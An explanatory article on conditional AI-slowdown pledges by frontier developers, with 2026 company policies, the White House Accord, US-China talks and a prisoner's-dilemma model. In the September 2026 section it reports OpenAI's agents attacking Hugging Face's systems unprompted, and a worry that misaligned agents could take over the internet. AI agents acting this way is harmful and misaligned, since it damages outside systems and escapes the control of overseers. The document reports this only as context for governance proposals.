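# Conditional "I will if others will" pledges in AI development

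## What is an "I will if others will" pledge, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In AI development, a conditional pledge is a public promise to make a sacrifice, such as delaying the next model or testing it for longer, if specified rivals do the same or something comparable. Governments have long made similar promises in arms control and climate talks. They became a practical matter for AI in 2026, when senior people at several leading companies said publicly that the technology might soon have to slow down, and that no company could realistically slow down alone. These companies are frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects whose AI models are at or near the most capable in existence. Frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

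### Why slowing down alone is unattractive

A developer might want three extra months to test its next model. If its rivals also wait, nobody loses ground and everyone ends up with a better-tested product. If they don't, the developer falls behind. Not waiting looks better in both cases, because the developer gains a lead over rivals who wait and keeps level with those who don't. The rivals can reason the same way, so they all carry on, perhaps at a speed they all consider too high.

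This pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because somebody else might get ahead is usually called race dynamics. Journalists also compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory with the same structure, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People inside the companies describe their position similarly. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

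There are few hard numbers on what a company loses by slowing down alone, and most come from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece hostile to Anthropic, quotes the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Prospectuses list many risks, so the warning is little help in estimating the size of the loss. The same piece quotes an estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Companies also have investors to consider. Fortune (2026) reported in June that three of the main AI companies were approaching stock-market listings, with Anthropic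 valued at $965 billion, and described a coordinated pause as unlikely under those conditions.

It is less clear whether a company that stopped building the best models would lose staff. Researchers might leave, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they had turned down took an interest in the practice once the recruits told them this. Anthropic was at the front while it recruited these people, so his account doesn't show what would happen to a company that fell behind.

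Safety-minded developers also often mention influence over how others build AI. Amodei holds that a company can do more to improve the industry's practices when it leads. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. But every developer that thinks itself more careful than the rest can use this argument, and each one that does adds to the speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) is harsher, concluding in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own racing induces others to race.

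Coming second is worse for a state that expects AI to decide military power than for a company, which can still license the winner's product or sell itself to the winner. Amodei (2025) argued in the Wall Street Journal that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and able to do work such as designing new weapons. He concluded that the United States needed to stay ahead of China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, warned that access to advanced chips could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Statements like these may increase fear in China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another,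 which then arms in turn.

### What a conditional pledge does, and what people confuse it with

The pledge addresses one part of this problem, the fear of being the only one to stop. Suppose company A promises to slow down if B does. A gives up nothing until B joins, and B learns that it would not be slowing down alone. Anthropic made a statement of this kind in June 2026, writing that it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. The obvious complaint is that a company can make such an offer without giving anything up. The Tech Trenches piece called Anthropic's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will always refuse.

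On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This promise is unconditional because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI or any other rival does. Häggström (2026) reproduces the wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers the offer hopelessly small. On the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended that the law require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He called the 14 days an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen the period, so the gap between 14 and 60 days may not simply reflect the disadvantage of going first.

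An if-then commitment depends on what an AI model can do. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes it as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. His example is a model whose advice could give a novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer who finds that ability may release the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from a determined user, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't do both should not release or keep the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by the time Karnofsky wrote.

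An if-then commitment can also depend on what rivals do. Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary commitments might contain an escape clause, under which a developer may stop complying if someone who isn't complying gets close to building a more capable model. With this relaxation clause, the developer restrains itself until a rival's conduct releases it. A conditional pledge has the opposite default, since the developer races until its rivals agree to restrain themselves. The two can lead to the same behaviour when everyone knows what everyone else is doing, but not when developers are unsure, because each then keeps to its default.

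Some proposals combine "I will if others will" pledges with if-then commitments. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause certain work, and that other developers be notified and pause as well. The first pause is triggered by a model's capabilities, as in an if-then commitment, but the restraint then extends to competitors.

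A conditional pledge also differs from a binding treaty or contract, which all the parties have agreed to and which gives each a legal complaint if another breaks it. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles. A company can make a conditional pledge without any such agreement, by posting it on its website, even if its rivals never reply. An assurance contract falls between the two: each signer takes on an obligation only once enough others have signed. The number or share required is called the participation threshold.

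A general appeal asks other people to act without committing its signers to anything. The best-known case in AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were asked to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No developer promised in the letter to stop if the others did, although its call for everyone to stop together slightly resembles a conditional pledge. *Pacing the Frontier* is also an appeal, even though Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but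 none of them committed to using those tools.

### The parts of a pledge

Imagine that company A announces the following. It will begin no training run above a stated size for six months, if companies B and C also begin none, starting on the day that any of the three finds a model able to do most of its own research and development, with an outside auditor to decide disputes. Every conditional pledge has some version of these parts, or a gap where one of them should be:

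- The party that promises, here company A. It could equally be a government.
- The act. A stops large training runs, but it could have offered to hold back a release instead. The choice matters: as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports, Elon Musk of xAI thought research itself unlikely to slow, while companies could still withhold new capabilities from the public.
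- The condition, meaning which others must do what before the promise binds.
- The trigger, the event or finding that starts the restraint.
- The end, which might be a date, a safety result, or the discovery that somebody has cheated.
- The judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the others have done their part.

An "I will if others will" pledge has a condition, which concerns what rivals do, and may also have a trigger, which is usually something about the technology. Without a trigger, the pledge takes effect as soon as the rivals join. A plain if-then commitment has a trigger but doesn't depend on what rivals do.

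A trigger also answers an objection about timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The comparison is debatable, but a pledge triggered by a particular test result avoids using its six months on models too weak to be informative.

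### Pausing and pacing, verifying and detecting

A pause stops specified work for a time. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and the companies now prefer this word. Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting training, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The milder word wins more support. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it was a good choice for the July statement because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Häggström objects to the mildness, comparing the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car but proposes to drive somewhat slower.

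A pledge to pause is easier to check than a pledge to slow down, because a training run has either started or it hasn't. Slowing down means going slower than the company otherwise would have, and outsiders can't see how fast that would have been. When Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, the Tech Trenches author pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. A pledge to slow down can avoid this problem by fixing a rule in advance, such as a waiting period of a set number of days, though outsiders still need some way to see whether the company follows it.

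Defection means continuing to race, openly or in secret, after promising restraint. Detection means noticing some of it. Verification is a higher standard, because the other parties must be able to satisfy themselves that a promise is being kept. An example of detection is B seeing an unexplained surge in the electricity use of one of A's data centres and asking questions. If B sees no surge, it learns little about whether A is keeping its promise, because A may be training somewhere else. In Anthropic's view, even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies, since training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. The incentive to cheat is also large, as whoever carries on while the rest stop could take the lead.

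### Would the racers like to stop racing?

Everything above assumes that the developers would prefer a joint slowdown to the race they are in. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the heads of the laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. By 2026 there was better evidence from the developers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July statement as companies, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

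The evidence is still weak, since endorsing a request for tools requires almost nothing of a company. The signers were also a small minority of employees. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, although senior researchers signed at a higher rate.

Some people doubt Anthropic's motive for suggesting a coordinated pause. The company raised the idea days after filing confidential papers for its stock market listing, and Fortune noted the suspicion that the warning served to stir up excitement about its products. Others doubt the danger itself. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the project's own research disputing that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that research is right, a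 joint slowdown gives up useful technology for little gain, and the race is ordinary competition that nobody needs to escape.

The origin of the race is also disputed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the threat of Chinese competition to head off regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind China. If this account is right, the companies helped create the pressure that they now say prevents them from slowing down. The pressure could still be real today, but the account is a reason to be careful with a developer's claims about its rivals' intentions.

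The hardest case for a conditional pledge is a participant who would rather win than slow down together, because they gain nothing from the offer, however believable it is. *Please don't win the AI race*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, tries to change that preference by arguing that an American victory would end in catastrophe for Americans even if the AI stayed under control. Governments had not accepted this view in September 2026. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

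Amodei would like companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, but he also insists, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The same developer may therefore be glad to leave one race while trying to win another, and the rivals named in a pledge's condition determine which race it addresses.

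## What have AI companies and governments pledged so far?

Since 2018, companies have made pledges that depend on their rivals' conduct, but as of December 2026 no frontier developer appears to have slowed down because a rival agreed to do the same. In most of the early pledges, a rival's behaviour could only release the company from a duty, as in the relaxation clauses described above. Most offers to hold back if rivals do the same date from 2026. The steps that followed were either taken by companies alone or did not require anyone to slow down.

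### Company policies from 2018 to early 2026

OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It left the details to be settled case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

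This is only loosely an "I will if others will" pledge, because the rival has to be trustworthy and nearly finished but doesn't have to slow down or promise anything. If OpenAI kept its word, only one of the two projects would remain, and it could take its time. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to finishing, and a company that considers itself careful may never find a rival that deserves its help. The clause is even harder to apply in a close race, because one company has to be visibly ahead. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. OpenAI had not stood aside for anybody by then.

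OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an if-then policy that sets out which safeguards the company must have in place before it releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements, and judge that this change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

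The public admission helps rivals, who could not respond to a change they didn't know about. However, one careless developer can trigger the clause, even if all the others keep strong safeguards. It is unclear whether the clause still applied in December 2026.

Google DeepMind made a similar but more general statement in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless developers adopt them broadly, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. For example, if one company guards its model against theft but another leaves an equally capable model exposed, thieves can take the second. This comes close to "we will if others will", but Google DeepMind said only that it might not adopt the safeguards if others didn't, and did not promise to adopt them if others did.

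Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with a duty to pause that does not apply if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning, as in the previous section, is that stopping alone may only hand the lead to somebody else. But if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the duty will seldom apply, and when it does, it can only last about as long as the lead. If every frontier developer adopted the same rule, at most one of them would have a duty to pause at any time, and the others could catch up until that duty lapsed as well.

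None of these policies commits a company to slow down when its rivals do. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand that its CEO, Demis Hassabis, publicly say the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to stop too. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos reportedly asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so.

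That answer is some evidence of what Hassabis would prefer. Still, he was answering a hypothetical question, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has made no such promise. His condition of "every company and every country" is also the highest possible participation threshold, since a single refusal would leave it unmet. A Google researcher who commented on *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 listed Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down, which is a weaker position than agreeing to slow down.

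### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had systems for verifying each other's restraint and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer is one sentence near the end of a long article about AI systems that do AI research.

Two things must therefore happen before Anthropic acts. First, somebody has to build verification methods good enough to show that developers around the world have stopped or slowed, and that no bad actor is secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Then the other frontier developers have to slow down as well. Anthropic didn't say how many, but elsewhere in the article it described a meaningful slowdown or pause as one that several well-resourced developers, in several countries, agree to under the same conditions. In practice, this probably means that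 at least one Chinese developer must take part.

The words "we expect that we would" are also softer than "we will", and the offer lacks several of the parts listed in the previous section. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its offer specifies none of these. A rival who wanted to accept in June could not have known how much slowing Anthropic would consider comparable, or how long Anthropic would keep its own development slowed.

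Neither condition held by December 2026. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote in July that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, and the developers kept training new models. Anthropic had promised to help with verification by researching it and organising conversations among policymakers, researchers and other AI companies. But it could not, on its own, make its rivals do their part.

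Anthropic also explained why it did not stop. It wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, because it would change who was in front without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. In November the company nonetheless delayed a training run unilaterally, so it evidently came to see some value in going first.

The reception was mixed. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought that Anthropic did not really want a pause, while Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, called the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently. A commentary from China's Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), overstated the article by describing it as a call for the world's major AI laboratories to slow down or pause. Anthropic wrote that the world should have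 the option of a slowdown, and said what it expected to do if others slowed down.

### The July statement

In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing but offered no restraint of their own. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Their request corresponds to half of the condition in Anthropic's June offer, which is that means of verification exist. Anthropic made this connection itself in its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, writing that its research from the previous month pointed to the need for such tools.

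The developers have turned to the government instead of arranging a slowdown among themselves because, Fortune (2026) reported, they want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Starting the rules for everyone on the same day would solve the problem of who goes first, which Anthropic's offer leaves unsolved.

One signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote next to his signature that he would like AI laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Another, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, was more pessimistic, writing that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Both were commenting in a personal capacity. The statement is evidence that many people inside these companies see a coordination problem, but it doesn't commit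 any company to a solution.

### September 2026: outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September, Amodei went further than his company had in June and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down now. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone having asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought that if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use that time to reduce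 the danger greatly.

He proposed a plan with three steps, which the parties need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
- Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
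- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to accept the evaluators immediately, without requiring anything of its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its employees. The company gives up some secrecy but does not have to slow down. The arrangement could support a conditional pledge because evaluators could later tell one company whether another was keeping its promise. Amodei called it the key step for verifying any pacing commitment.

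Altman soon announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in. Alberto reports that Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's proposal too, but Altman added a commitment. His promise is the clearest case in this record of one frontier developer matching another's step, which in this case was unconditional. This is some evidence for going first when the step requires little sacrifice, but it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would have matched a delay.

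By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also invited researchers from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures AI capabilities, to examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. The arrangement can therefore produce information awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. Rivals would need such information to know whether a slowdown was real.

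Amodei's proposal that companies agree on limits made less progress. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that Trump described it as "morally binding". Amodei later wrote that the accord had advocated industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators.

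The signers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Nvidia is mainly a chip maker, but the other five build their own models, so the accord covers much of American frontier AI development. It covers no Chinese developer. On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry it out, and CNA (2026) reported the dates they set. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and announce a process for internal controls. These controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

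The accord is reciprocal in that rivals accepted the same duties on the same day, but no company's duties visibly depend on whether the others fulfil theirs. The duties concern supervision, and a company could fulfil all of them while training its next model as fast as it can. If the auditors turn out to be competent and independent, they might become part of what a later slowdown needs, but the companies had not yet reached the first deadline when they met in December.

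### November 2026: a delay without a condition

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns basic abilities from a large body of data. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety progress by January was not satisfactory.

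The delay did not depend on what any rival did, so it wasn't a conditional pledge. Tech Trenches compares it with the June offer and concludes that it "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", since Anthropic alone decides when its progress is satisfactory. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

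UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes in some detail what Anthropic did with the time. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It began training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make the models harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This is roughly what one would hope for during a delay, although the figures come from Anthropic.

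Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, stopping all work at Anthropic for six weeks would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. But UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

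Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But the company did put new general releases on hold. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the hold lasts until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of this to prospective investors on 26 October, when it said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches, generally hostile to the company, accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that investors didn't regard the delay as very expensive, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

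Häggström tries to estimate the effect of the essay's other voluntary measure, the 14-day rule, by supposing that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude models to reach the level of capability that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delay would be 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that he hoped for in September. The calculation is too simple because it treats all waiting time as lost, although researchers can keep working with the previous model.

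Besides the waiting period, Amodei made a larger request for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved correspondingly. A government agency would set the thresholds. According to Diario TI, he argues that self-regulation is insufficient because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. The same worry leads companies to make their promises conditional. A law would bind every company within its jurisdiction, so none of them would have to wait and see whether the others join, but it would leave open the question of what China does.

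Amodei also wrote, in a parenthesis in the essay, that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a much stronger commitment than any other in this section, because Anthropic would stop whether or not its rivals did. It is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of the company's own policy, under which the duty to pause applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead. It is also in tension with his statement, in the same sentence, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Perhaps he means that Anthropic would stop if it thought safe AI impossible, but would continue if it thought safe AI possible and its present safeguards inadequate. Rivals would probably be unwise to rely on this promise, since it was made only in passing.

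A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. UA.News gives its title as "Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future". They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. A developer could move to the next capability tier only after showing that it had safeguards against that tier's risks, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

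Altman and Brockman want all AI companies to agree on the same safety rules, because otherwise a cautious company would lose to competitors that ignore the risks. This resembles an if-then commitment for the whole industry. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control by building it. But they did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and UA.News does not report that OpenAI has postponed any training run.

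In the statement, OpenAI says it wants to track how capable its models are by their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and promises to publish the results regularly. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Before OpenAI could promise to stay below a certain level of capability as long as Anthropic did, the two companies would have to agree on the same test. Otherwise, neither could tell from the published numbers whether the other was above that level.

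Google did not visibly slow down either. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show that Google refused to match it. In early December, Anthropic seemed to be the only company waiting, though a rival might still respond after January.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

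The US and Chinese governments began formal talks about AI under the previous US administration. Bill recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a piece for the newsletter Sinocism, that they first met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents publicly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two countries have come to a mutual restraint on AI. It restricts only one use of the technology, which both governments had good reasons to avoid anyway, and does not limit the speed of development.

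Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, Amodei said he hoped they might agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a blog post that quotes him and ridicules the idea. His longer-term aim was a joint speed limit on AI progress, which he expected to be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to keep going. It makes sense to start with the ban, because a government may not want AI-designed pathogens anyway but has strong reasons not to slow its AI programme. The blogger objects that even this more modest agreement would be hard to check, because the work can take place on computers that outsiders never see.

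On 25 September, the US government announced that its summit with China had produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Either government can use the incident channel to warn or question the other when an AI system does something dangerous. This might prevent a misunderstanding and could be a first step towards verification, but neither side has to slow anything down to use the channel.

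The next exchange was due by November, when Trump and Xi also planned to meet again. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei praised the White House for the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation. He did not mention a joint limit on development, though he would surely have welcomed one.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to slow down if the other does. When Trump rejected a slowdown in the remarks quoted in the previous section, he made no exception for a deal with China, at least in Alberto's account. Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as a way to hold China back and accused him of trying to preserve American dominance and exclude China from the global governance of AI. But the newspaper was responding to an American executive's plan, and Beijing might respond differently to an offer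 from the US government.

The newspaper's complaint has some merit, though. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The Chinese government could see this as an invitation to slow down while staying behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement.

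In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to the Singaporean newspaper The Straits Times, a freelance policy adviser argues that it is unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate.

Others have proposed topics for the two governments to discuss in the meantime. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to explore pacing during their September talks, starting by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing AI research. The Sinocism proposal calls for quarterly meetings of senior officials, preferably in Switzerland, on subjects such as nuclear command, biological catastrophes and notification of AI incidents. Its author doubts that the politics will allow even that, and his initial list of subjects does not include limiting the speed of development.

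### The pledges compared

In the table, a pledge counts as a reciprocal limit only if a party would restrain its AI development in return for restraint by others. Anthropic's June offer and Hassabis's answer qualify, but neither has taken effect. The US-China arrangements don't qualify because they are only talks.

| Who and when | What they offered | What it requires of others | Position in December 2026 |
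|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | To stop competing with another project and assist it | The project is safety-minded and close to AGI first | OpenAI has not stood aside for anyone |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards that it may relax | Rivals keep comparable safeguards on high-risk systems | Unclear whether the clause still applies |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Safeguards that it might not adopt alone | Other developers adopt similar ones | No fixed threshold for adoption by others |
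| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, February 2026 | A duty to pause that depends on its lead | Competitors are significantly behind | American companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Personal support for a pause | Every other company and country joins | Condition not met |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | An expectation that it would slow down or pause | Other frontier developers do so verifiably, using systems that do not yet exist | Condition not met |
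| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No restraint; a request for tools | The US government supports an international effort | An appeal, not a pledge |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Access for embedded evaluators | Nothing | Under way; OpenAI has promised the same |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Nothing beyond signing; all six companies accept the same duties | Voluntary; deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |
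| Anthropic, November 2026 | A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Nothing | Under way; no sign of a matching delay |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Limits on capability that rise as safety improves | The industry agrees on common rules | A proposal |
| United States and China, September 2026 | An incident channel and a dialogue | Both governments take part | Talks, with no limit on development |

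## When does a conditional pledge change what rivals do?

A conditional pledge can change what a rival does if both parties would rather slow down together than race each other, and something gets them to start. Either condition can fail, as a small example with two companies shows.

### Two companies and a registrar

Companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. The payoffs below measure how much each company likes each outcome, counting money, safety and anything else it cares about. A's payoff comes first.

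| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to slow, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing, so it still races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3 by slowing.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND devised it in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both betrayed.

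An unconditional promise doesn't help here. If A promises to slow down and keeps its word, B's best reply is still to race.

Now each company may file a form with a registrar they both trust. The form reads "I slow if you slow". If both file, the registrar makes both slow down. Otherwise the registrar does nothing, and both race.

If B files, A gets 3 by filing and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 2 either way. Filing is therefore never worse for A than refusing, and it is better if B also files, so A doesn't have to trust B or guess what B will do.

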